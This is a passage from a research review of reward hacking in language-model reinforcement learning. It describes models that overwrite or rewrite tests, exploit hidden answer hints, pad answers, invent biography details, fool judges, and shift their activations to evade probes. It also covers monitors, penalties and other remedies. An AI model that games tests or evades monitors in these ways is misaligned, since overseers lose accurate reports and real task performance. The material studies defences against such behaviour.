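Wu and Tang measured the finished models' exploit rate while the models could still rewrite the tests. They then protected the tests and measured pass@1, the share of problems solved on a single attempt. Each cell gives the exploit rate first and pass@1 on LeetCode second.

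| Training | Phi-4-mini | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Tests open to rewriting | 99.9% / 1.2% | 78.9% / 1.9% |
| Same, with a penalty from a judge model | 31.6% / 8.1% | 23.6% / 4.3% |
| Same, with a subtracted shortcut penalty | 64.8% / 4.2% | 47.8% / 3.0% |
| Same, with a multiplied shortcut penalty | 24.9% / 12.0% | 15.1% / 5.1% |
| Tests protected throughout | 2.5% / 15.2% | 1.9% / 6.8% |

Phi-4-mini solved 15.2% of the problems after training with protected tests and only 1.2% after training with tests it could rewrite. Neither version could cheat during Wu and Tang's evaluation, so the difference cannot come from counting cheated passes as failures.

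Habit may still explain part of the difference. On HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, the Phi-4-mini that had learned to exploit its tests scored 57.3%, and the one trained on protected tests scored 68.2%. On MBPP, another such set, the scores were 48.2% and 52.4%. The exploiting model could evidently still program, but on problems like those in training it may have stopped writing serious solutions because it had learned to rewrite the tests instead. This distinction doesn't help a user who needs the problem solved, but a habit may be easier to reverse than a missing skill.

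The two shortcut penalties in the table use a signal from inside the model. Wu and Tang wrote 80 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the speaker was gaming a measure or doing the work properly. They averaged the difference in the model's internal activations over 60 of the pairs to get a "shortcut direction", and used the other 20 to check it. During training, they scored each attempt by how far its activations pointed in this direction and standardised the scores within each group. The multiplied version changes an attempt's reward r to

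r′ = r · (1 − α · σ(z))

if its standardised score z is above the group's average, where σ(z) is a number between 0.5 and 1 that grows with z. With α = 1, Phi-4-mini still exploited 84.0% of the time. With α = 2, the setting in the table, the figure fell to 24.9%. The formula suggests why. At α = 1 an exploit keeps up to half of its reward, which can still beat failing, while at α = 2 the reward of any attempt with an above-average score turns negative. That includes honest attempts that happen to score above average, although the penalty barely changed Phi-4-mini's results when the tests were protected (15.0% compared with 15.2%).

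Wu and Tang also tried both penalties on Qwen3 models, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-8B, the multiplied penalty cut the exploit rate from 75.2% to 16.0% and raised pass@1 from 14.0% to 24.5%.

Wong and colleagues also compared the trained models with the model before training, running each setting ten times and measuring performance with the exploit disabled. Under the judge's penalty, Qwen3-4B performed only slightly better than before training and far worse than the same model trained with no exploit available. When the penalty came from a probe, a small classifier run on the model's activations, Qwen3-4B performed slightly worse than before training. Hundreds of training steps in these runs therefore taught the model little or nothing about the task.

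### Making honest passes less scarce

Wu and Tang suspected that models return to exploits because they get too little reward from solving problems legitimately. When they replaced the medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones, Phi-4-mini kept solving problems and never returned to exploits. Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, still did. The models made 256 attempts at each step, and Wu and Tang then limited how many of the correct ones could contribute to the update. As they lowered the limit from 50 to 10, both models returned to exploits sooner.

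Wong and colleagues found much the same with Qwen3-4B. Without a monitor, the model came to exploit the tests in all ten runs on hard problems. On easier problems, it did so in only 60% of runs, and about 70 steps later on average. Models trained on the easier problems scored about 4 points higher on the same final test. Extending the easy runs from 400 steps to 800 changed little, so the easier problems did not seem to just delay the exploits.

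Apart from difficulty, honest passes can be scarce because some training tasks reject correct work, like the faulty benchmark tasks that OpenAI and others found. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) notes that a group with no correct attempt contributes nothing to a GRPO update. If an honest solution cannot pass, the attempts are wasted or, worse, the agent finds an exploit and the task teaches it only to cheat.

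The Qwen team built a second agent to find such tasks. It explores the project, runs commands and reads the tests, then judges whether the instruction is clear and whether the tests match it. The team's examples of bad tasks include:

- an instruction that consists of the words "do-while loop", with tests that also require unrelated operators;
- an instruction that refers the reader to a private Slack channel;
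- a request to fix an import error, with tests that check only unrelated physics calculations;
- a test that accepts an output message only if it contains the original programmer's typo.

On tasks that people had labelled, the version that most accurately judged whether a task's tests matched its instructions had access to the reference fix. It approved 87% of the tasks where the two matched, and 76% of the tasks it approved did match. Tasks that a Qwen model never solved were much more likely to be faulty than tasks it usually solved, so a developer who keeps unsolved tasks as hard cases will keep many faulty ones.

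Training on the filtered tasks improved Qwen-Turbo's results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro and left its SWE-bench Verified results about the same. These are ordinary scores, so the gains don't depend on the monitor's definition of a clean pass, but they don't measure honest skill either. This experiment and the monitoring experiment used different versions of Qwen-Turbo, so their gains can't simply be added together.

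### Holding training to a trusted direction

Exploits can be harder to spot in mathematics, where a model may not leave a command that reveals them. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) trained models on problems that contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number. Training accuracy rose steeply while test accuracy stagnated. The models often wrote plausible working that never mentioned the hint. To find out which answers didn't rely on the hint, the researchers replaced it with a wrong one and checked whether the model still got the problem right.

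Unlike that check, their detection method does not require knowing where the hint is. It computes how the model's weights would have to change to make a given response more likely, compresses the result and sorts the responses into two clusters. A reviewer labels the clusters after inspecting 16 examples from each. Fine-tuning the model on responses selected this way reduced exploits and improved performance on the real task.

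*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of hidden hint but tried to constrain training itself. In an honest run, the main direction of weight change stayed fairly steady, with a similarity of about 0.8 between steps 20 and 80. In a run that learned the exploit, the similarity was about 0.2 lower.

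Their method begins with a short period of training on clean examples. A singular value decomposition splits the resulting change in each weight matrix into separate directions and ranks them by size. The method keeps the K largest as the columns of a matrix U, and from then on replaces each gradient G, the update that reinforcement learning calls for, with

G′ = U Λ Uᵀ G,

where Λ gives the larger directions more weight. Any part of the update that points outside the trusted directions disappears, including, with luck, the part that teaches the exploit.

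The table gives the average reward on problems without the hint, at its peak and after one and two passes through the training data.

| Method | Peak | One pass | Two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.390 | 0.000 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.525 | 0.440 | 0.000 |
| Trusted directions, K = 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
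| Trusted directions, K = 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Trusted directions, K = 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

The first row is unusually direct evidence of displacement. The model's score without the hint reached 0.505, then fell to zero as training continued, while its reward on problems with the hint rose to about 0.9. Gradient regularisation and sharpness-aware minimisation, two existing ways of stabilising training, slowed the fall but didn't prevent it.

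Most of the new method's benefit comes from keeping what the model had learned, since its best peak is less than 4 points above that of ordinary training. A developer could do nearly as well by stopping ordinary training at its peak, but would need a test without the exploit to identify that peak. Deng and colleagues describe the study as preliminary, and it covers one model with 3 billion parameters and one kind of exploit. The protection also may not last, since with K at 5 or 10 the model started to exploit the hint at about step 200. The table may stop just before that point, because two passes through the data seem to take about 190 steps. With K = 1, the model did not start to exploit the hint during the 400 steps of training.

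## What inaccurate detectors and blunt remedies cost honest performance

Most remedies, unlike Deng and colleagues' method, need to recognise an exploit, and if the detector mistakes honest work for one, training discourages that work. Other remedies need no detector but change what the model practises, or hide information it could use honestly. A remedy can therefore stop the exploits and still leave the model little better at the task than before training.

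### Penalties and screening

The most detailed comparison of remedies uses Wong and colleagues' loophole, in which Qwen3-4B can overwrite the function that runs the tests. Each problem mentions this function by name. As in Wu and Tang's work, a correct answer earns 3 points and code that compiles earns another 0.5. A successful exploit also earns a total of 3.5 points.

The simplest remedies act on whatever the monitor flags. A penalty usually subtracts 3 points here, so an exploit that the monitor catches earns the same 0.5 as a wrong answer. Screening removes the flagged attempt from the update, so the model learns nothing from it and the attempt no longer counts towards its group's average.

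In its first experiments, in 2025, the team ran each setting three times. Before training, Qwen3-4B tried to overwrite the tests in only 0.09% of responses. After training with no remedy, it exploited the tests in 79% of its attempts at new problems, and in another 14% it overwrote them even though its solution was correct. With a perfect monitor, which had the true labels, the exploit rate was about 0% under penalties and 0.9% under screening. The model also solved at least as many problems as one trained with the loophole closed.

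Less accurate monitors reduced honest performance more. Monitor accuracy correlated with the share of problems the finished model could solve, at 0.83 under screening and 0.75 under penalties. At the same monitor accuracy, screened models scored about 2.3 points higher on solving problems than penalized ones (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). But screening was less reliable at stopping exploits, and the exploit rate rose above 20% in four screening runs and only one penalty run.

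### What a false alarm does to honest work

Under GRPO, a penalty for one suspicious line counts against the whole solution. Suppose the model attempts a problem 16 times without exploiting anything and gets it right 3 times. Also suppose the monitor wrongly flags one correct attempt and one incorrect one. The table shows each attempt's advantage.

| Attempt | Number | No false alarms | Flagged attempts penalised | Flagged attempts screened |
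|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, not flagged | 2 | +2.08 | +2.19 | +2.45 |
| Correct, flagged | 1 | +2.08 | −0.15 | none |
| Wrong, not flagged | 12 | −0.48 | −0.15 | −0.41 |
| Wrong, flagged | 1 | −0.48 | −2.48 | none |

With penalties, training slightly discourages the flagged correct solution. It discourages the flagged wrong attempt more strongly than it encourages either of the other correct solutions, even though most of that attempt's code may be sensible. The wrong attempt's low reward also pulls down the group's average, so training hardly discourages the other 12 wrong answers. Screening wastes one correct solution but adds no penalties, which is consistent with its small advantage in the experiments.

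Screening can also fail when the monitor flags much of a batch, because few attempts are left and any exploit it missed makes up a larger share of the update. In one of the 2025 runs, a probe began screening out more than half of the attempts, and the exploits it missed soon dominated training.

### Can a perfect monitor beat a closed loophole?

In the 2025 runs, training with a perfect monitor, which raises no false alarms, did better than training with the loophole closed, though one might expect the two to match. The team suggested two explanations. Models might do something like exploiting even when there is no loophole, or exploiting might go along with poor reasoning in general, so that discouraging exploiting improves reasoning.

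Neither explanation fits the rewards under a penalty. An exploit that the monitor catches earns 0.5, and the same answer would earn 0.5 with the loophole closed, because its code is wrong. Almost every other answer also earns the same in both settings, so the penalty discourages bad habits no more than ordinary training does. Newer data from Wong and colleagues also count against the first explanation. Printed output with labels such as "Example 1", one sign that a model is writing its own tests, appeared in 4.8% of exploits by unmonitored models but in 0.0% of responses from models trained without the loophole.

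The prompts did differ, because only the version with the loophole mentioned a test function. The gain could also be due to luck. It was statistically significant, but the significance test averaged each problem's scores over the three runs before comparing them, so it did not account for differences between runs.

Later accounts are more cautious. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a 2026 workshop paper on the same coding loophole, describes the best remedies as comparable to training without the loophole. Wong and colleagues ran each setting ten times for their November 2026 paper and concluded that no remedy fully stopped the exploits without affecting performance.

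Even with perfect labels for screening, exploits took over in four out of ten of the newer runs. The labels count an attempt as an exploit only if its solution is wrong. An attempt that overwrites the tests and also solves the problem stays in the update and earns full reward, so the model can come to overwrite tests more often. When the model overwrites the tests and gets the problem wrong, screening discards the attempt, so the model receives no penalty.

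### How accurate a monitor has to be

A comparison of average rewards gives a rough answer. Let p be the share of honest attempts that solve the problem, f the share of honest attempts that the monitor wrongly flags, and m the share of exploits that it misses. With a penalty of 3 points, the average rewards are

0.5 + 3p − 3f for an honest attempt, and

0.5 + 3m for an exploit.

Honest attempts therefore earn more on average when p > f + m.

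Wong and colleagues simulated imperfect monitors by flipping a random share of the true labels. With 10% flipped, an exploit earns 0.8 on average. An honest attempt earns the same at the start of training, when the model solves about 20% of problems, and about 1.25 by the time exploits usually take over, when it solves about 35%. With 30% flipped, an exploit earns 1.4, while an honest attempt earns only 0.65 even at a 35% solve rate.

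The same rule applies to real monitors. Before training, Wong and colleagues measured the error rates below on responses to held-out problems. The probe had learned from general examples of deception, not from examples of this loophole.

| Monitor | Exploits caught | Honest attempts flagged | Honest solve rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 20% |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 60% |
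| Judge: Qwen3-235B | 67% | 3.5% | 36% |
| Judge: GLM 5.1 | 67% | 4.2% | 37% |
| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 59% |

The judges did not do much better than the simulated monitor with 70% accuracy, although by this measure they should have. Simulated monitors matched or beat real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, both at suppressing exploits and at preserving performance. The simulated monitors' errors are random, so the model cannot learn to cause them, but it can learn to add the kind of explanation that fools a judge.

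The two judges in the table have almost the same error rates, but the model trained against GLM 5.1 ended up solving 19.4% of the test problems and the one trained against Qwen3-235B only 12.7%. GLM 5.1 is the more capable model and lost less accuracy as training went on. Letting the judge reason before answering helped Qwen3-235B and made GLM 5.1 worse.

### Heavier penalties and more sensitive monitors

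In theory, a heavier penalty can make up for a poor monitor. If the penalty is w times as large, honest attempts earn more when

p > 1 − w(1 − f − m).

Doubling the penalty lowers the solve rate needed with the simulated 70%-accurate monitor from 60% to 20%. No penalty helps if the monitor is no better than chance, because f + m is then 1.

Wong and colleagues found that heavier and more frequent penalties suppressed exploits better, and that light ones failed. But the heaviest penalties sometimes destroyed the model's performance. When the penalty rose with the monitor's score and was doubled, 40% of runs collapsed. The model stopped trying to solve the problems and submitted answers such as a function that just returns its input. These answers received little reward, but still more than honest attempts that failed and were flagged, because the monitor did not flag them. Overall, only 12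 of 670 runs had a collapse of any kind.

In another run, a very sensitive probe flagged about 60% of responses early in training. The model never exploited the tests, so every flag was a false alarm. Training still changed the model's internal activations until the flags had almost stopped. The share of known exploits that the probe could catch fell from 89% to 48%, though the model's answers showed no sign of the change. Screening with a probe avoided this shift, but some exploits still got past the probe.

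Wong and colleagues then tried to improve the monitors in two other training environments. They made the monitors more sensitive, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and used either a more capable judge or a probe that screened attempts instead of penalising them.

In the first environment, the model answers questions from patients who each suggest a diagnosis, which is wrong half the time. An answer that agrees with a physician's earns 1 point, and a wrong answer that agrees with the patient earns 0.5. The improved probe caught 75% of the answers that wrongly agreed with the patient, but it also flagged 48% of the rest. Screening with it still lowered the exploit rate by 22.4 points, to about the level of training without the loophole, and reduced accuracy by only 1.2 points. The improved judge lowered the exploit rate by 23.2 points without reducing accuracy.

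In the second, the model writes short biographies. The reward adds scores for detail, correctness and quality but counts detail double, and the model learns to exploit this loophole by adding invented dates and names. Correctness is the share of claims supported by the start of the person's Wikipedia article. The total, unlike the reward, counts all three scores equally, and it subtracts a small penalty for overly simple writing.

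| Model | Detail | Correctness | Quality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| Trained without the loophole | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 | about 1.4 |
| No monitor | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 1.46 |
| Original judge | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 1.34 |
| Improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 1.25 |
| Improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 1.36 |

The improved judge eliminated the padding and almost tripled correctness, but the model trained with it had the lowest total score of any trained model. A developer who compared the remedies by total score would reject the only one that worked. Even with the improved judge, though, correctness stayed well below the 0.49 that the model reached without the loophole.

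### Filtering the examples before reinforcement learning

Developers can also intervene before reinforcement learning, when they often fine-tune a model on worked examples from a stronger one. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when some of those examples contain exploits. In their task, the model has to combine a set of numbers to reach a target. It receives and returns two files, one for its answer and one with the test, so it can pass by changing the target or rewriting the test. The researchers can always check whether the arithmetic is right.

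Of 16,000 examples collected from OpenAI's o4-mini, 15,599 passed the test, about 1.2% of them by cheating. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not learn to exploit the test with reinforcement learning alone. When it was first fine-tuned on the passing examples and then trained with reinforcement learning, it exploited the test in up to 96% of its answers.

Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning kept exploits near zero throughout reinforcement learning. The model's true success rate reached about 78%, the highest under any remedy. Filtering requires a reliable check of which solutions are really correct, but developers only have to run that check once, on a fixed set of examples.

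Penalties also preserved honest performance, as the true success rate recovered and kept improving. A correct solution earned 1 point and an exploit earned 1 − p, with p set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Even under the heaviest penalty, an exploit still earned more than a failure. But GRPO compares each attempt with its group, so training discourages an exploit once honest attempts succeed more than 1 − p of the time. A heavier penalty lowers that threshold, which fits Khalifa and colleagues' finding that heavier penalties suppressed exploits better. Among HumanEval solutions that passed the visible tests, penalties also reduced the share that exploited those tests, for instance by hard-coding the expected answers, from 38% to 15%.

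These penalties had an advantage over Wong and colleagues' monitors. There is no honest reason to edit the target or the test in this task, so a simple comparison of the files before and after detects every exploit without false alarms. Accurate detection is harder in real software projects, where a good fix often includes changes to the tests.

Khalifa and colleagues also tried adding an instruction not to modify the test, in a stricter and a milder version. The instruction suppressed exploits faster than penalties did. But a developer who tracked only the exploit rate would not have noticed that the true success rate fell to zero under the stricter version and levelled off near 40% under the milder one.

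### Asking for the exploit in training

Inoculation prompting takes the opposite approach. Developers ask the model to use the exploit during training and drop the request after training. They hope the model learns to exploit tests when asked to, rather than as a general habit.

In Countdown-Code, the training prompt explained how to override the test. The model did so almost every time during training, but almost never once the prompt stopped requesting it. Its true success rate was low early in training and only partly recovered, perhaps because a model that overrides the test on nearly every problem gets little practice at solving them.

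The method was less dependable on Qwen3-4B. In the 2025 experiments, some runs rarely exploited the tests after training, while others did so almost every time. A prompt that described the loophole in detail gave the best protection but also lowered performance the most.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, offer a possible reason for such uneven results. They fine-tuned 120 models under different system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's request. The learned behaviour tended to spread to other prompts when the training prompt put the model in an internal state close to its default, and to stay with the training prompt when that state was more distant. For Qwen3-4B, this distance had a correlation of 0.72 with how narrowly the behaviour spread. Inoculation may therefore depend on whether the request puts the model in a state far enough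 from its default.

### Limiting how far the model drifts

Zhao and colleagues used this idea to design a remedy that needs no detector. They train the model under one system prompt and penalise it for moving away from its original behaviour under the default prompt:

L = L_RL + w · KL(new model ‖ original model, both under the default prompt).

L_RL is the usual reinforcement learning loss, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ. The original model almost never overwrites tests, so the penalty is high if that habit spreads to the default prompt. A more common method, policy KL, applies a similar penalty to the answers the model gives in training.

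They compared the methods on the Qwen3-4B coding loophole, with three runs each and 150 held-out problems. The figures below are averages over four system prompts.

| Method | Problems solved | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.5% | 0% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| Policy KL | 40.3% | 0% |
| Inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 37.6% |
| Default-prompt penalty | 44.2% | under 0.1% |

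The default-prompt penalty kept the whole gain of about 4.5 points, while policy KL kept less than 1 point. Inoculation kept none and still left many exploits. The difference in exploits is far too large to be due to chance. The accuracy figures are less certain because a single run on 150 problems has a standard error of about 4 points. Zhao and colleagues tested policy KL at only one strength, and a weaker version might have kept more of the gain. Their own method lost accuracy when they made it stronger.

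In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, ordinary GRPO improved accuracy even though the model exploited half the problems. About 94% of its answers were either correct or exploits, so the exploits seem to have mostly replaced failures. Wong and colleagues found greater harm, with exploits preventing the model from learning most of what it otherwise would have. Zhao and colleagues trained for only 200 steps, half as long as Wong and colleagues, so the damage may not have had time to appear.

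*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* describes another such penalty, which limits changes in how the model predicts the text of the prompt but does not restrict its answers. On three tasks, the penalty kept exploit rates under 3%, while ordinary training produced rates of up to 100%.

### Hiding the tests or making them read-only

Restricting access to the tests can prevent some exploits without further training. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how this affects honest performance. They changed the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the task description, and told the models to follow the description. A model that does so must fail the tests, so any pass is an exploit.

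Hiding the tests reduced exploits to almost zero but also lowered scores on the original tasks. The models could no longer run the tests to find mistakes sooner. Making the tests read-only stopped the models from editing them and restored honest performance.

Read-only tests help most against models that cheat by editing the tests. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly cheated this way, so making the tests read-only removed their main exploit. GPT-5 and o3 also used exploits that work on read-only tests, such as code that recognises the test inputs or redefines "equal" so that every comparison succeeds.

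Zhong and colleagues found a similar trade-off with feedback. Letting models see which tests failed and resubmit raised their average score on the original tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the exploit rate on one set of impossible tasks from 33% to 38%. Giving models a way to stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's exploit rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss on the original tasks, but it reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less.

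The prompt's wording also mattered. On a set of simpler programming problems, a strict prompt that told GPT-5 to stop and explain if a test was wrong lowered its exploit rate from 92% to 1%. The prompt made no significant difference to scores on the original problems. A strict instruction had ruined honest performance in Countdown-Code, but that model was still being trained under the instruction.

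## When the grader itself rewards length, flattery or guessing

Some scoring rules reward shortcuts directly, so a model can gain points without a leaked fix to copy or skewed data that makes the background a useful cue. A test that counts only right answers rewards lucky guesses, and a judge who likes long answers rewards padding. An honest model has to lose points on such measures, and the only remedy is to change the scoring.

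### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they state plausible falsehoods with confidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual grading helps the problem persist. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing scores p on average, while abstaining scores 0. Guessing therefore never lowers the expected score, even for a stranger's birthday, where p is about 1/365.

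"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for admitting uncertainty. On SWE-bench, one of the nine, an agent that reports it could not find the bug gets the same zero as one that submits a wrong patch. The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to grade answers to real users' requests, but its instructions may still lead the grader to score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains factual errors.

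SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, records wrong answers and missing answers separately. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses it to compare two of the company's models:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |

The older o4-mini scores 2 points higher on accuracy, but it is wrong almost three times as often. When gpt-5-thinking-mini does answer, it is right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini.

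### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t and charging t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. A model that is right with probability p then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

by answering. This is positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. So answering pays only if the model is more than t confident. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint misprints it as 2.)

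Applied to the SimpleQA results, the rule gives these scores per 100 questions:

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 22 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −4 | −51 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −56 | −201 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −212 | −651 |

The exact threshold has very little effect on which of the two models ranks higher. They tie when the penalty for a wrong answer is 2/49 of a point (about 0.04), and gpt-5-thinking-mini leads at any larger penalty. But at t = 0.75 both score below 0, which is what a model would score by refusing every question.

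That rescoring is a little unfair, because neither model was told about the penalty. A model told that it would lose 3 points for a mistake might have answered less often. The later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), therefore recommends stating the scoring rule in the prompt.

Kalai and colleagues reran SimpleQA on GPT-5-mini and o4-mini with a prompt saying that abstaining earned nothing and that they should always guess. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 16.0% with the ordinary prompt to 21.8%, while o4-mini's stayed about the same, going from 20.6% to 20.2%. The models' order reversed, so the ordinary accuracy score had partly measured willingness to guess. GPT-5-mini answered about 62 more questions in every 100 but got only about 6 more right, so it had evidently been abstaining mostly on questions it would have got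 wrong.

They also tested a simple remedy on four larger models. The model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Each cell below gives the result without the remedy and then with it. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which corresponds to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Net score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 43 → 52 |
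| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 5 → 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 2 → 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 7 → 14 |

With the check, Grok 4 gave 13 fewer right answers and 32 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. For all four models, a developer would reject the check based on accuracy but adopt it based on the net score.

With the rule stated in the prompt, the remedy improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. At zero, the team used a different procedure, in which the model picks the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so that result is less impressive than it sounds. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check.

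### Whether models follow a stated threshold

The four large models abstained more as the threshold rose, but smaller ones may not. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At t = 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models more cautious, but with that line the rate changed by less than a percentage point, and without it the rate fell slightly.

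Moon also checked whether the models' decisions contradicted each other. A model that declines a question at one threshold should not answer it at a higher one unless its confidence has changed. In the worst case, a model broke rules like this on 40% of the questions. These models had learned that "I abstain" was an acceptable reply but were not comparing their confidence with the threshold, so an evaluator who saw only the 91% would have wrongly concluded that they were careful.

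Developers can also leave the rule out of the prompt and penalise errors afterwards. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) does this for commercial products that answer questions from a company's documents. It deducts 4 points for each wrong answer, so answering raises a product's expected score only when it is more than 80% confident. This measures what customers get, since few state a threshold when they ask a question. Kalai and colleagues concede that advantage. But the evaluator has to choose the penalty, and a different choice can change the ranking.

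Training can use the same idea. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewards models for saying "I don't know" during reinforcement learning. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

### Hallucination benchmarks in 2026

AA-Omniscience, a prominent benchmark of this kind from Artificial Analysis, mainly reports the percentage right minus the percentage wrong on difficult questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. When it launched in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and *AA-Omniscience* gives the best score as 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus. By October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The new version is harder because the company removed questions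 that most models could answer, so the real improvement is larger than the difference between these scores.

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Since its net score is 46, it must be wrong on about 22% of the questions and leave about 10% without a full answer. Gemini 4 Carbon's figures imply that it is right on about 59% and wrong on about 5%. Fable scores higher than Carbon if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half a point, which might be appropriate for someone who checks every answer anyway. With a penalty of 3 points, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable about 2.

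Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right. It shows how often a model answers wrongly when it doesn't know, but on its own it rewards declining to answer. A program that always printed "I don't know" would score a perfect 0%. On the earlier version of the benchmark, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters.

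### Why longer answers win

For open-ended requests there is usually no answer key, so developers rely on preferences. A person or a model compares two answers and picks the better one. Developers then often train a reward model on thousands of such choices. The standard formula, which Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) use in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

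where r is the score that the reward model gives an answer and σ turns the difference into a probability.

Longer answers are often better because they cover more. If raters chose the longer answer most of the time, a reward model can predict many of their choices by scoring longer answers higher, much as the bird classifier predicts labels from water. Miao and colleagues report that reward models tend to favour longer outputs even when these are no more helpful. A language model trained against such a reward learns to pad its answers.

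One remedy trains the reward model to keep only the information that predicts people's choices. This raised win rates, with GPT-4 as the judge. But the filter may not remove length, because length helps predict those choices. GPT-4 also favours verbose answers, so win rates it judges need a separate check on length.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) offers such a check. AlpacaEval has a model judge compare each system's answers with those of a fixed baseline and reports how often the system wins. The length-controlled version fits a statistical model of the judge's choices, roughly

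P(win) = σ(q + φ · d),

where q is the system's advantage in quality, d measures how much longer its answer is, and φ is how much the judge cares about that. It then sets d to zero and recalculates. Suppose a system wins 65% of its comparisons and the length term accounts for all of its advantage. Its length-controlled win rate is then 50%.

The correction estimates how a system would score if its answers were as long as the baseline's. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that this estimate is reliable only if each system writes both short and long answers. If a system always writes long answers, there is no evidence of how its short ones would score, and AlpacaEval does not check for this.

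Even a win rate corrected for length can change with answer length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), researchers gave the same 8-billion-parameter model different length limits, and its length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. Some of that range may reflect real quality, since a very short answer can leave out something useful. The researchers propose putting the desired length in the prompt and checking whether the model keeps to it. Like a stated penalty for errors, this tells the model how its answers will be graded.

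### A judge that clicks the buttons

Graders also reward length when the answer is a program. *The Verification Horizon* describes how the Qwen team trained models to build web pages, where passing tests is weak evidence that a page looks right and works. The team first used static judges, language models that score a page from screenshots, sometimes along with its source code. One version checked each page against a list of about 26 requirements.

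On 671 tasks, this judge ranked eight models in much the same order as people did, with a rank correlation between 0.81 and 0.91. But it agreed with people on individual pairs of pages only 34% to 41% of the time. Averaging over many tasks can hide such errors when the judge is used to rank finished models. A model in training, though, is rewarded one page at a time and can learn which errors raise its reward.

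Models trained with the static judges learned to write more and more styling and script code, which raised their scores. A static judge can read the code for a menu but can't open the menu to test it.

The team then built an interactive judge. A planning model reads the page's structure and the requirements, then lists actions to take, such as clicking a button or filling in a form. A program carries out these actions in a real browser and records what happens. A judge model scores frames from the recording, together with the source code, against the requirements. Models trained with this reward reached higher test scores than those trained with either static judge, while the length of their code stayed stable. The team published these results only as curves. The judge model still reads the source code, so padding might raise the score a little, but extra code that does nothing in the browser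 offers much less benefit than it did with the static judges.

In a separate experiment, the team had an intermediate version of Qwen-Plus build each page four times, used the interactive judge to select the best attempt, and fine-tuned the model on the selected pages. The model's score in the team's human evaluation rose from 78 to 84, which shows that the judge picks pages people like. Its rating on an automated benchmark also rose, from 1509 to 1545, but this is weaker evidence because that benchmark uses the interactive judge too. The team reported no comparison with a static judge, so it is unclear how much of the gain one would have achieved.

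### Flattery

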